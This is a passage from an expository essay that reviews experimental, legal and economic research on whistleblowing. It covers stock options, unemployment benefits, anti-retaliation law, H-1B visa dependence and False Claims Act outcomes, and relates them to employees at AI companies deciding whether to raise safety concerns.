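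In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson studied the timing of vesting. They recruited 211 people, mostly managers and executives, who had received stock options from an employer. Participants read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is overstating the company's earnings. Options make up about 80% of the manager's pay, and the first quarter of them can be exercised either the next day or in four years, depending on the version. The option price was either $20 or $40 while the shares traded at $30, so the options were either valuable or worthless for the moment. Participants rated how likely they would be to use an anonymous hotline, from 1 to 7.

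| First options can be exercised | Option price $20 | Option price $40 |
|---|---|---|
| The next day | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| In four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

People with valuable options about to vest were the most willing to report. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that an employee like Elena, four months from her vesting cliff, would delay a warning, because someone whose options vest tomorrow has to wait only one day, and an anonymous report is less likely to lead to dismissal. The differences were also small, with vesting and option price together explaining less than 2% of the variation in answers. A separate group who answered without the stock option conditions averaged 5.85, not significantly different from the option holders' 5.69.

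Among participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their shares after discovering the accounting problem. When Scheetz and colleagues asked, 85% said they realised that this was insider trading. The intention to sell was unrelated to the intention to report, so an insider's sale is poor evidence of whether that person will report a problem.

*Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) found that a longer vesting period for restricted stock was associated with more whistleblowing at public companies but less at private ones. If this held for AI companies, the same vesting schedule could have opposite effects before and after a company went public. The studies are too few and their results too mixed to predict reliably how any particular stock grant will affect an employee.

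People's answers to a scenario can also differ from what they do. Vadera, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2025), in *Bridging the Chasm Between Intentions and Behaviors*, combined a field study with an experiment that followed people over time. They found that top managers' communication about values affected whether employees intended to report, while systems for accountability and retaliation affected whether they acted on that intention. A scenario can therefore capture what people think they ought to do but miss the fear that later stops them. None of these stock scenarios measured whether reports were accurate, since every participant read about the same real fraud.

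### When the wrongdoing is uncertain

An employee at an AI company may have to decide whether an odd test result is a sign of danger, and colleagues with the same data may disagree. Brazel (2020), in *Reporting Concerns About Earnings*, studied a task with some of this difficulty, in which a chief financial officer reviews accounts that someone else prepared. The officer has to recognise a possible fraud before deciding whether to report it, so making reporting safer will not lead someone who misses the problem to report it.

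Mechtenberg and colleagues repeated their test of the rule that protected only confirmed reports, but this time investigators missed 30% of real misconduct. True reports fell slightly, from 92% to 86% among unproductive employees and from 80% to 76% among productive ones, which could be chance. Employer misconduct rose from 20% to 32% of rounds with unproductive employees and from 46% to 65% with productive ones.

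The employee in the laboratory experiment knew the truth, but an engineer at an AI company may be unsure. Suppose she thinks a hazard is 60% likely to be real and expects investigators to confirm 70% of real hazards. If the law protected only confirmed reports, she would have a 42% chance of protection. That rule filtered out lies best in the laboratory, but it could silence honest people who are unsure. US and UK law generally requires a reasonable belief instead, which would protect her even if she turned out to be wrong, but also leaves more room for unfounded claims.

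Employees also need access to the evidence, which the experimenters gave them. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which a manager who finds a safety flaw chooses whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to a regulator. Managers in the model tell workers about flaws when rewards for reporting are moderate but stop when rewards are very large, and serious flaws can then go unresolved.

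## Natural experiments on job loss and immigration status

A dismissed employee in the Hamburg experiment lost less than €3. Economists use natural experiments to study what people do when a real job is at stake. In these, an event such as a rise in unemployment benefits or a cut in work visas changes how much losing that job would hurt them.

Safety complaints rise and fall for reasons other than a new rule, such as a construction boom or a well-publicised accident. To estimate the rule's effect, researchers take the change in complaints from before the rule to after it among the workers it affected, and subtract the change among similar workers it did not affect. The figures in this invented example are safety complaints per million workers.

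| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that raised benefits | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| State that kept benefits the same | 90 | 100 | +10 |

The estimated effect of the higher benefits is 30 − 10, or 20 complaints per million workers. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that complaints in the two states would have risen equally if neither had changed its benefits. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether complaints in the two states moved together in earlier years.

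The 20 extra complaints come from people who would have kept quiet under the old benefits. An outsider needs to know about these people when interpreting silence. If a regulator follows up their complaints, researchers can also see whether their concerns were real.

### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

Each US state sets its own weekly maximum for unemployment benefits. Employees who think their workplace is dangerous can complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses large increases in benefits to test whether employees are more willing to complain when they would receive higher benefits if they were fired.

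Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that when unemployment benefits rose, employees filed more complaints about individual facilities, and OSHA recorded more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where the researchers expected retaliation to be more likely.

That concentration fits the inequality G + R > p × C. Better benefits reduce C, the harm a worker would feel from retaliation, but this matters mainly to people who think retaliation is likely. If benefits cut C by 0.2, p × C falls by 0.1 for someone who sees a 50% chance of dismissal, but by only 0.01 for someone who sees a 5% chance. If higher benefits had simply made people complain more readily, complaints would probably have risen at well-run firms too.

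The rise in violations and penalties suggests that at least some of the people who had kept quiet knew about real hazards. It doesn't show that the extra complaints were as accurate as the earlier ones, because inspectors who visit more workplaces will find more violations even if the tips are poor. Higher benefits may also have led to more unfounded complaints, as protecting anyone who reported did in the Hamburg experiment.

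Even with better benefits, most people who could complain to a regulator probably don't. Weil, Costa and Schneider surveyed US retail and food service workers and found that 38% had experienced labour law violations. Only 26.5% of those workers complained to anyone, mostly to management, and 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency. The researchers link this gap to fear of retaliation.

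Unemployment benefits are too small to matter much to someone at an AI company. California has long capped them at $450 a week, so 26 weeks of benefits would bring Elena $11,700, less than two weeks' salary. She would need far more than that in savings for the kind of cushion that benefits give a warehouse worker.

### Laws against retaliatory dismissal

Benefits reduce C by making dismissal less painful, while laws against retaliation are meant to reduce p by making it less likely. Since the late nineteenth century, the usual rule in the United States has been at-will employment, under which an employer can dismiss someone for any reason. In 1959, state courts began to make an exception for employees who follow public policy or refuse to violate it. A 1973 case extended this "public policy exception" to injured workers who claim compensation, and a 1981 case extended it to whistleblowers.

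Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied how the exception spread. Only California had it in 1970, but 15 states had adopted it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. A judge can set such a precedent only when a suitable case comes to court, so the timing depended largely on chance. Earlier research had found that politics and the economy were weak predictors of the timing.

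Johnson and colleagues measured serious injuries rather than complaints. An employer had to tell OSHA when an accident killed a worker or put three or more in hospital, and OSHA then had to inspect. The researchers used the number of these inspections per 1,000 workers as their measure. They compared the exception with two kinds of state statute, one protecting whistleblowers and the other protecting workers who claim compensation for an injury.

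| Protection | Estimated fall in serious injuries | How well the result held up |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy exception | 12.8% | Similar in every version of the analysis |
| Whistleblower statute | 8.3% | Varied, and sometimes not distinguishable from zero |
| Statute for compensation claims | 3.1% | Never distinguishable from zero |

Before adoption, injury rates in the states that adopted the exception had not been falling faster than in other states. They dropped within a year of adoption and stayed lower for at least five years. Separate records covering only deaths at work gave almost the same estimate of the exception's effect, and the researchers found no change in accidental deaths outside work.

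The exception also accounts for part of the national fall in fatal injuries at work. Between 1980 and 1994, the rate of these injuries fell by 41%, while the share of workers in states with the exception rose by 45 percentage points. A 12.4% reduction for 45% of the workforce lowers the national rate by about 5.6%, roughly 14% of the total fall. Johnson and colleagues kept that estimate in the version they published in 2024.

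They think injuries fell because employers who could no longer fire people as freely removed more hazards. To check, they examined inspections that OSHA had scheduled without being prompted by a complaint or accident. In their most detailed analysis, which left out construction, the severity of violations fell by 13.5% after a state adopted the exception. The simplest version showed almost no change, so the evidence that injuries fell is stronger than the evidence about why they fell.

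If they are right, counting complaints would underestimate the law's benefit, because some hazards would be gone before anyone could report them. Injury counts avoid that problem, but they don't measure how many people spoke up. The exception also protected injured workers who claimed compensation. Those claims raise an employer's insurance costs, so whistleblowing may explain only part of the improvement.

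The statutes probably had weaker results because of their penalties. An employee who sues under the exception can seek punitive damages, which have no fixed upper limit, while most of the statutes allow only compensation for what the employee lost. The statutes that do allow punitive damages reduced injuries more than the others. The 1970 federal act that created OSHA has a similar weakness, since it forbids retaliation for safety complaints but sets no fine for it. In a 1990 government survey, fewer than 10% of OSHA inspectors said that workers could definitely complain without fear.

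The exception reduced injuries much more at workplaces with a union than at those without one, even though union contracts often already forbade dismissal without good reason. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it helped more at unionized workplaces because unions tell members about their rights and help them file claims. An employee without a union has to get that help from a lawyer or a well-informed friend, which takes money or connections.

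Laws can reduce the threat of lawsuits as well as dismissal. Many US states have passed anti-SLAPP laws to stop companies from using lawsuits to silence people who speak about public issues. In *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, Bozos and colleagues compared workplaces within the same firm across different states. Injuries fell at workplaces in states that adopted these laws, and fell more in industries where workers change jobs more easily. This suggests that legal protection and good job prospects elsewhere work better together, perhaps because someone safe from a lawsuit may still fear being unable to find another job.

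### What a visa holder faces after dismissal

The H-1B, the visa that ties Elena to her employer, is for jobs that need specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. It lasts three years and can be renewed for three more. Technology companies use it the most, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). H-1B workers can change employers if the new employer files a petition for them, but those partway through applying for permanent residence may have to repeat some of the process.

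*Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026) describes the grace period after a job loss, which lasts up to 60 days but ends early if the worker's authorised stay runs out. The rule took effect in January 2017, and a worker can use the grace period only once in each authorised stay. It does not in itself permit work, and officials may shorten or refuse it. It also covers the worker's dependants, so a dismissal can force a whole family to leave.

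In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed to abolish the grace period after job loss for holders of the H-1B and several other visas. These include the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability that some leading researchers hold. Workers would generally have to leave as soon as the job ended unless they had another right to stay, according to IANS's *US proposes end to H-1B job-loss grace* (2026). De Guzman's *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (2026) reported that some would be immediately removable.

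The department argues that these visas exist for a particular job, so the right to stay should end when the job does. It also expects the plan to reduce administrative work. In a comment for the US Chamber of Commerce, Shen asks the department to withdraw or narrow the plan, arguing that the grace period lets employers recruit people the government has already vetted. The 60-day rule was still in force when the Chamber filed the comment on November 6.

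In September 2025, President Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, reports that officials clarified a month later that the fee applied only to people outside the country, so it did not affect renewals or students already in the United States. It also reports that one federal court upheld the fee in December 2025, but another ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax.

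An appeals court refused to suspend the June ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). In September, the president extended the fee for another year, but a judge in a separate case blocked it within two weeks. By late November the department had suspended the fee while the litigation continued.

A second fee is still a proposal. In August 2026, the government published a plan to charge $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual limit. By law, immigration fees may not exceed what it costs to process applications. The department argues that this fee would comply because it would also pay for work at other agencies, including the departments of Labor and State. AIP expects legal challenges.

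These fees affect speaking up indirectly. Someone who already holds an H-1B from one company normally doesn't count towards the annual limit again when moving to another, so the proposed fee would not usually apply to Elena's next employer. It would matter more to a foreign graduate of a US university who is working on temporary permission and hopes to get an H-1B. A frontier AI company could easily pay $103,265 to keep a researcher like this, while a small non-profit might not be able to. The researcher's other job options would therefore depend more on a few rich employers.

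A fee on people outside the country and the loss of the grace period could also reinforce each other. If dismissed workers had to leave before finding a new sponsor, some might need a new petition from abroad, and the new employer could have to pay the fee.

### Visa cuts and accounting irregularities

Dependence on an employer could make an employee more willing to go along with wrongdoing. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Does U.S. Immigration Policy Facilitate Financial Misconduct?*, tested this among accountants. An H-1B accountant who refuses to change a figure, or reports the manager who asked for the change, risks losing both their job and the right to live in the United States. If managers know this, companies that rely on H-1B accountants should find it easier to misreport.

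The annual limit on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 for the 2004 fiscal year, so companies that had relied on the visa for accounting roles could no longer hire as many people on it. Dai and colleagues found that accounting irregularities at those companies fell by 2.3 percentage points. The fall was larger where H-1B employees had more influence on financial reporting, and where they had fewer job opportunities. The link between H-1B use and irregularities was also stronger at companies whose investors paid close attention to short-term earnings, which gives managers more reason to misreport.

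Dishonest managers may deliberately hire people who can't easily say no, in which case the visas would be a sign of a dishonest company rather than a cause of misconduct. The researchers addressed this possibility with visa lotteries. When employers ask for more visas than the limit allows, the government draws the winners at random. Two companies may both want a foreign accountant, but only one gets the visa. Because the companies' intentions are similar, those intentions are unlikely to explain a later difference in irregularities. The lottery results supported the main finding.

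However, a lottery can't show why the visa made a difference. A company that loses the draw may hire a citizen instead, who could differ from the foreign accountant in experience or training as well as immigration status. The finding on job opportunities helps explain the difference, because an employer's power over a visa holder would matter more when other jobs were scarce, while differences in training would not obviously do so.

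Dai and colleagues observed misconduct but not whether employees kept quiet about it. Their results could mean that accountants noticed false figures and said nothing, or that accountants entered false figures themselves because a manager told them to. In the first case, a company's visa holders know about the problem and might reveal it to an outsider if their position were more secure. In the second, they took part and would have to incriminate themselves to reveal it.

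The misconduct records may also hide part of the effect, because they usually include only irregularities that someone discovered. If visa holders also kept quiet about what they saw, some misconduct at companies that relied on them would never have been recorded. The records would then understate misconduct at those companies before 2004, and the estimated fall of 2.3 points would be too small.

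### Immigration enforcement and safety complaints

In July 2005, construction workers at an air force base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, received notice of a mandatory safety meeting. The notice appeared to come from OSHA, but immigration agents had sent it, and they arrested the undocumented workers who attended. In the following years, safety complaints fell substantially at workplaces in the state with many Hispanic workers and stayed about level at those with few.

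*Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) describes this raid and then studies a much larger change, a federal programme called Secure Communities. Local police had to send immigration authorities the fingerprints of people they arrested, and the authorities could then start deportation proceedings. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013. People who feared deportation, for themselves or a relative, had a new reason to avoid any contact with government, including OSHA, even though OSHA is independent of the immigration authorities and the programme had nothing to do with workplace safety.

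The researchers compared industries with different shares of Hispanic workers before and after their counties joined, using counties that joined at different times. This adds a third comparison to the two in the earlier example, so a recession affecting everyone in a county should not distort the result. They also checked whether the recession of those years had hit some groups harder.

They estimated that the programme reduced complaints by at least 18% at workplaces with only Hispanic workers, relative to workplaces with none. Serious injuries at those workplaces rose by at least 16% and perhaps by as much as 30%. Few real workplaces have only Hispanic workers or none. If the effect is proportional, a workforce that is 30% Hispanic would have made about 5–6% fewer complaints.

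Together, 18% fewer complaints and 16% more injuries mean 29% fewer complaints per serious injury, yet a regulator who looked only at complaints would have seen an improvement. Regulators depend on signals like complaints because they can inspect so few workplaces. OSHA inspected less than 1% of the eight million workplaces it regulated in 2016, and complaints prompted about a fifth of its inspections in the decade to that year.

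Grittner and Johnson found signs of this problem in records from before the programme. Industries with more injuries in a county generally had more complaints the following year. But as the share of Hispanic workers rose, injuries increased while complaints decreased. That comparison doesn't prove the cause, since the industries may have differed in many ways. The staggered start of Secure Communities gives better evidence that fear was part of the reason.

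The researchers found that inexperienced workers replacing Hispanic workers who had left did not explain the increase in injuries. OSHA recorded more safety violations at workplaces with more Hispanic workers, which suggests that employers took less care once complaints became less likely. A revised version of the study, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), reached the same conclusion.

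The data are for industries within counties, so they can't show which individuals stopped complaining. Some were probably citizens worried about a relative or colleague. At workplaces with a union, the effects on both complaints and injuries disappeared. Unions can help members file complaints anonymously, so the worker at risk doesn't have to approach the government alone.

### AI researchers who need a sponsor

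An AI researcher on an H-1B has little in common with an undocumented construction worker. The researcher is in the country legally, probably earns enough to pay an immigration lawyer, and may get several job offers within days of leaving. The accountants in Dai and colleagues' study are more similar to the researcher. The effect in that study was larger for people with fewer job opportunities, so it is probably smaller for researchers whom every major AI company wants to hire.

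But a visa holder needs a new employer to file a petition before the grace period ends. Suppose a sought-after researcher has a 25% chance each week of finding an employer who will. The chance of finding none in the grace period's eight full weeks is 0.75⁸, or 10%. If a bad reference from the former employer reduces the weekly chance to 10%, the chance of finding none rises to 0.9⁸, or 43%. A citizen with the same reference would search longer, but a visa holder who found no employer in time would have to leave the country or find another legal basis for staying.

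If the government abolished the grace period, even a researcher with excellent prospects would need a new sponsor ready on the last day of work. This is possible for someone who plans to resign, but much harder for someone whose employer dismisses them without notice after they raise a concern. A cautious researcher might therefore wait to raise a concern until they have another job, by which time the company may have released the product they were worried about.

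A rival company might hire the worker at once, as OpenAI did with the co-founder whom Thinking Machines Lab dismissed. But rivals may be more wary of someone known for warning regulators than of someone who quarrelled with a competitor, especially if they are building similar systems. A university job could also let the worker stay in the country, since universities are exempt from the annual H-1B cap, but universities hire slowly and pay much less.

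The number of people in this position matters for interpreting silence. Foreign-born researchers are common in the field. MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, examined authors at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. It found that about 38% of top researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so more than 60% had taken it abroad.

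These figures are only a rough guide to frontier AI companies in late 2026, because they are four years old and include universities. Some people who studied abroad are US citizens, and many others have since become permanent residents, who can stay in the country if they lose their jobs. The government also publishes the number of H-1B petitions it approves for each employer, but one person can account for several petitions, and the counts leave out staff on O-1 visas and recent graduates working on student visas.

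With a reliable figure, an outsider could look for signs of selection among those who speak. Suppose a company has 100 alarmed employees, 40 of whom hold visas that depend on a sponsor. If 20% of the others speak and visa holders are half as likely to, 12 warnings would come from people with a secure right to stay and four from visa holders. Visa holders would make up 40% of those who are alarmed but 25% of those who speak. A gap like this could also arise if visa holders were less worried, so it would not prove that fear had silenced anyone.

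Visa status probably also overlaps with other reasons for silence. People who have lived in the country longer are more likely to have permanent residence, and people who have worked at the company longer are more likely to have vested shares and savings. A recent arrival may have none of these. If the newest staff work most closely with the latest models, some of the people with the most current information also have the most to lose.

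The OSHA studies also concern hazards that a regulator can inspect and check against written rules. A worker who reports a missing guard rail can expect an inspector to confirm it. An AI researcher who worries about a model's behaviour may have no rule to cite and no agency that must investigate, which lowers G, the good a warning can do. Making dismissal less harmful to researchers would then prompt fewer extra warnings than it did among workers who could complain to OSHA.

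## Company and regulator records on stock options, wealth and rank

Court files, pay disclosures and tax records show what people did when their careers and money were at stake. But differences in employees' stock and savings rarely come from chance or a change in law, so employees with a lot may differ from those with little in other ways that the records don't capture. Most of these records also leave out misconduct that nobody exposed.

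### Who exposed large corporate frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits and removed those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who first revealed the problem. The companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled, so some of the cases may have been gross negligence or mistakes.

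The person the press called the whistleblower was not always the one who brought the scandal to light. The researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, although Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, is usually called the whistleblower.

In 64 cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 cases, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5% and financial analysts about 14%. Industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, 7%. Dyck and colleagues had put the employees' share at 19% in a 2007 draft.

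Employees have the best access to information, and Dyck and colleagues argue that few frauds can happen without several of them knowing. So at most of these companies, some employees probably knew and did not go public. But the 17% may be too low, because if an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the case would have been counted in the media's share.

The researchers examined 27 cases in which an employee exposed the fraud. The employee stayed anonymous in ten of them. Of the 17 who gave their names, 14 (82%) said their employer had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties.

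This often-quoted percentage comes from only 17 people. Those who expected the worst retaliation had the most reason to keep quiet, so the 17 may have suffered less than a typical employee would have. But the figure could also overstate how often speaking up leads to dismissal. Five of the 17 sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether their companies had fired them for raising the problem internally or they had exposed it in revenge for being fired.

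Financial rewards seem to have led some employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. These suits are more common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Two whistleblowers in the sample had received $35 million each, and a third had received $70 million.

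Health care might differ for other reasons. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees speak up more in regulated industries generally. They also controlled for the number of management layers, since people in flatter organisations may see more of what executives do, and the difference remained. Frivolous suits were a smaller share of suits in health care than elsewhere, so the rewards had not obviously attracted false claims.

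Without such a law, an employee has few ways to profit from exposing a fraud. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to bet against its shares but stopped when he realised this broke insider-trading rules. He gave information to a short seller, who paid him nothing, and to a lawyer, who gave him a small consulting contract. A newspaper refused to pay him, and the government would not hire him as a consultant.

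Reputation also seems to affect who speaks up. Among the financial analysts covering these companies, 50% of those who exposed a fraud were already on a magazine's list of the best in their industry, compared with 9.8% of those who didn't. The analysts who exposed frauds were also more likely to work at a prestigious bank. This could be because people listen only to analysts they already trust, because well-known analysts have less to fear from an angry company, or because better analysts find more frauds.

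An auditor who depends on a client's fees takes a bigger risk by exposing the client's fraud. Half of the audit firms that exposed a client's fraud lost the account within about a year. When someone else exposed the fraud, the audit firm lost the account about 15% of the time.

### Stock options at companies that misreported

A company's share price fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the exposure of a fraud, according to Dyck and colleagues. The same fall would cost Martin $2.4 million on his vested shares, twice the loss in the earlier example.

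Economists have two opposite expectations about employees who hold stock. As part-owners, these employees might want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company, or to hide it to keep the share price high. Dyck and colleagues tested the first idea by looking at the top quarter of companies by option value, where the average employee's options were worth more than $6,699. They found no sign that an ownership stake made employees more likely to expose fraud.

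Call, Kedia and Rajgopal tested the second idea in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016). If false accounts are propping up the share price, employees with stock options gain for as long as nobody challenges the accounts.

The researchers examined 784 shareholder lawsuits over alleged misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. They compared the options these companies granted to rank-and-file employees with grants at companies that faced no such allegation. Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) describes the comparison group as all the other companies in a large database of executive pay. The figures below are averages reported by Posner (2016).

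| Companies | Options granted to rank-and-file staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| No alleged misreporting | 1.62% |
| Misreporting, before it began | 2.17% |
| Misreporting, while it continued | 2.49% |
| Misreporting, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Misreporting, and an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Misreporting, and no employee blew the whistle | 2.44% |

The last two rows cover grants made while the misreporting continued. Companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than companies with one. Their employees also held options totaling 6.14% of the company's shares, compared with 3.47% at companies with a whistleblower.

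Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial reason to stay quiet. Rajgopal said it more bluntly in the press, "Companies compensate you for not speaking up." In the paper, however, they acknowledged that their evidence was circumstantial because they could not observe why employees spoke or kept quiet.

Sloan (2016), in a discussion published alongside the paper, also called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and argued that further research had to rule out other explanations. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, describe two explanations he proposed. A company short of cash may pay its staff in options to save money, and may also be more tempted to misreport. Or a company may misreport first, inflating its share price, and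 then find overvalued options a cheap way to pay people. In both cases, option grants and misreporting would rise together even if no manager had thought about whistleblowers.

The averages give some support to this objection. The accused companies' grants exceeded the comparison group's by 0.87 percentage points during the misreporting, but well over half of that gap, 0.55 points, existed before the misreporting began.

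Sloan's two explanations account less well for the difference between companies that had a whistleblower and companies that didn't. Industry might explain some of that difference. Whistleblowers who sue under the False Claims Act tend to work in health care or defence, while technology companies have traditionally granted the most options. Companies with generous options would then have fewer whistleblowers on average, even if options didn't affect anyone's decision. The number of whistleblowers was also small, as only about 10% of the companies had one, according to Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*.

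Morris also notes that the study includes only companies that were caught misreporting. If large option grants kept everyone quiet at other companies and the misreporting never came out, the study would miss the cases where options silenced employees most effectively, and so underestimate their effect.

Holderness and colleagues tested Sloan's explanations on different data, covering 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016. They studied earnings management, meaning choices that make a company's results look better than they are, whether or not anyone alleges fraud. Companies managed earnings more when rank-and-file employees had more options. Neither a shortage of cash nor overvalued shares explained this result, although cash-poor companies seemed to grant more options in a given year.

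This makes Sloan's explanations less likely in general, but it does not settle his dispute with Call and colleagues, because Holderness and colleagues did not study whistleblowing. They also could not tell whether employees had started the earnings management or executives had ordered it.

The details suggest ordinary employees were involved. The companies in the study improved their results mainly through operations, such as selling on overly generous credit or producing more goods than they needed, rather than through accounting judgements. Rank-and-file staff work more closely with operations than executives do. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) explains that the link with options was also stronger at companies with fewer employees, where one person's effort affects the share price more and colleagues watch one another more closely.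 The link was weaker at companies with more independent boards.

Salary may have the opposite effect from stock. *Why Do Companies Cook the Books?* (Murray, 2023) describes a study by Armstrong, Kepler, Larcker and Shi of pay records for the accountants who prepare the figures at 384 US companies. Companies that paid these accountants more in total had better financial reports, but those that paid a larger share as stock or bonuses tied to earnings had worse ones. Both patterns were stronger where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. But higher pay may also attract better accountants, so the improvement need not come from a greater willingness to object.

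These studies fit the earlier distinction between wealth that protects an employee and wealth that depends on the company, but applying them to AI companies requires a lot of extrapolation. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, $6,699 in options per employee put a company in the top quarter, compared with an average of roughly $44 million in stock at Anthropic. Employees with that much stock have far more to lose, but those who have sold some of it can also more easily afford to lose the rest, and no company in these studies had a workforce in that position.

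The studies also provide little evidence about restricted stock units, which make up much of the pay at AI companies. Holderness and colleagues had to exclude restricted stock because company records don't show how much of it goes to rank-and-file employees. Restricted stock units may affect people differently from options because they keep some value as long as the shares do, while an option can become worthless if the share price falls far enough.

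Options could also keep employees quiet even if no manager intended them to. AI companies grant stock mainly to recruit and keep staff, and rivals would outbid a company that didn't. Interpreting silence at such a company requires knowing how the stock affects employees, whatever the reason for granting it.

### What happened to people who sued under the False Claims Act

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, looked at many more whistleblowers than the 17 in the study of corporate frauds. They started with 5,138 lawsuits that private individuals filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012, then used court documents, career profiles and background checks to follow up to 1,168 of the employees who had sued.

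Most of these employees had first raised the problem inside the company. In court documents, 60% of those who did said that the company ignored the issue, and 10% said it tried to cover it up. Only 6% reported an internal investigation. Their companies fired 37% of them, harassed 16%, threatened 10% and demoted 6%, while another 7% quit. About 20% reported no retaliation, close to the proportion in Dyck and colleagues' small group, though Dey and colleagues also counted milder forms of retaliation such as threats. The figures come from the employees' own accounts and leave out anyone whose company fixed the problem, since that person had less reason to sue.

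These whistleblowers' later careers were better than the early retaliation might suggest. Dey and colleagues found online profiles for 89 whistleblowers who had worked at public companies. They took just over a year on average to find a new job. The new job was as good as the old one or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. In their most recent job, on average eight years after the lawsuit, 42% were working in a different industry. People whose careers went badly may be less likely to keep an online profile, so these figures could be too optimistic.

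The researchers compared each whistleblower's income with that of a colleague of the same gender and similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. Whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% (about $5,500 to $6,500) lower one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. Creditors were more likely to win court judgments against whistleblowers or claims on their property in the first years, but the researchers found no rise in bankruptcies and no meaningful difference in divorces.

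The researchers could not see anyone's pay, so they estimated each person's income from the median income of their neighbourhood. A whistleblower who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would show no loss, and one who moved somewhere cheaper to be near family would show a loss unrelated to work. The estimate is therefore better evidence that whistleblowers became poorer than it is of the size of their losses.

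### Rank and the cost of speaking

About 59% of the employees who sued were rank-and-file staff, 27% were middle managers and 4% were senior executives. Most companies have far more rank-and-file employees than managers or executives, so their larger share doesn't mean they are more willing to speak. Executives may well have sued more often in proportion to their numbers.

Companies responded in much the same way to whistleblowers of any rank, but lower-ranked employees fared much worse afterwards. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a summary of the research by Dey and colleagues, reports that most of the financial costs fell on rank-and-file employees, while middle and senior managers did not seem to suffer substantial ones. In the earlier inequality, p was similar for everyone but C was higher for lower-ranked employees. Time out of work may explain the difference. In the career profiles,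 rank-and-file employees took 1.4 years on average to find another job, while senior executives had no gap, though there were only six of them.

Rank was also a poor guide to whether a claim would succeed. Companies settled 25% of the suits filed by rank-and-file employees, 28% of those by middle managers and 33% of those by senior executives. A settlement is only a rough sign that a claim was sound, since a company may settle to avoid a trial and a true claim may fail for lack of documents. Still, an outsider who paid attention only to senior people would have missed most of the suits that settled.

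An AI company's hierarchy may not match these categories. A researcher who manages no one may earn more than a vice-president elsewhere and have several rival companies trying to hire them, so their job prospects elsewhere could resemble an executive's. A contractor who labels data or tests models for the same company would be closer to the study's rank and file.

### Rewards and the quality of claims

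Dey and colleagues calculated that an employee who sued could expect about $140,000. In their data, 18.5% of suits ended in a settlement, the average settlement was $3.8 million, and whistleblowers received about 20% of it.

0.185 × $3,800,000 × 0.20 = $140,600

That average is about twice the income a whistleblower would lose in a decade at $6,500 a year. But on these figures, fewer than one in five people would receive $760,000 and the rest would receive nothing. Those who were paid waited four years on average.

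The average gain from suing can mislead because, on a logarithmic measure of utility, losing a given sum matters more to someone with less wealth. Suppose suing costs $65,000 in lost income, with an 18.5% chance of a $760,000 reward. For someone worth $200,000, the expected change in utility is 0.185 × ln(895/200) + 0.815 × ln(135/200), or about −0.04. For someone worth $1 million, it is 0.185 × ln(1,695/1,000) + 0.815 × ln(935/1,000), or about +0.04. Suing therefore lowers the poorer person's expected utility and raises the richer person's, although both gain $75,600 on average. Rewards seem designed to stop wealth from determining who sues, but they can leave some of that effect in place.

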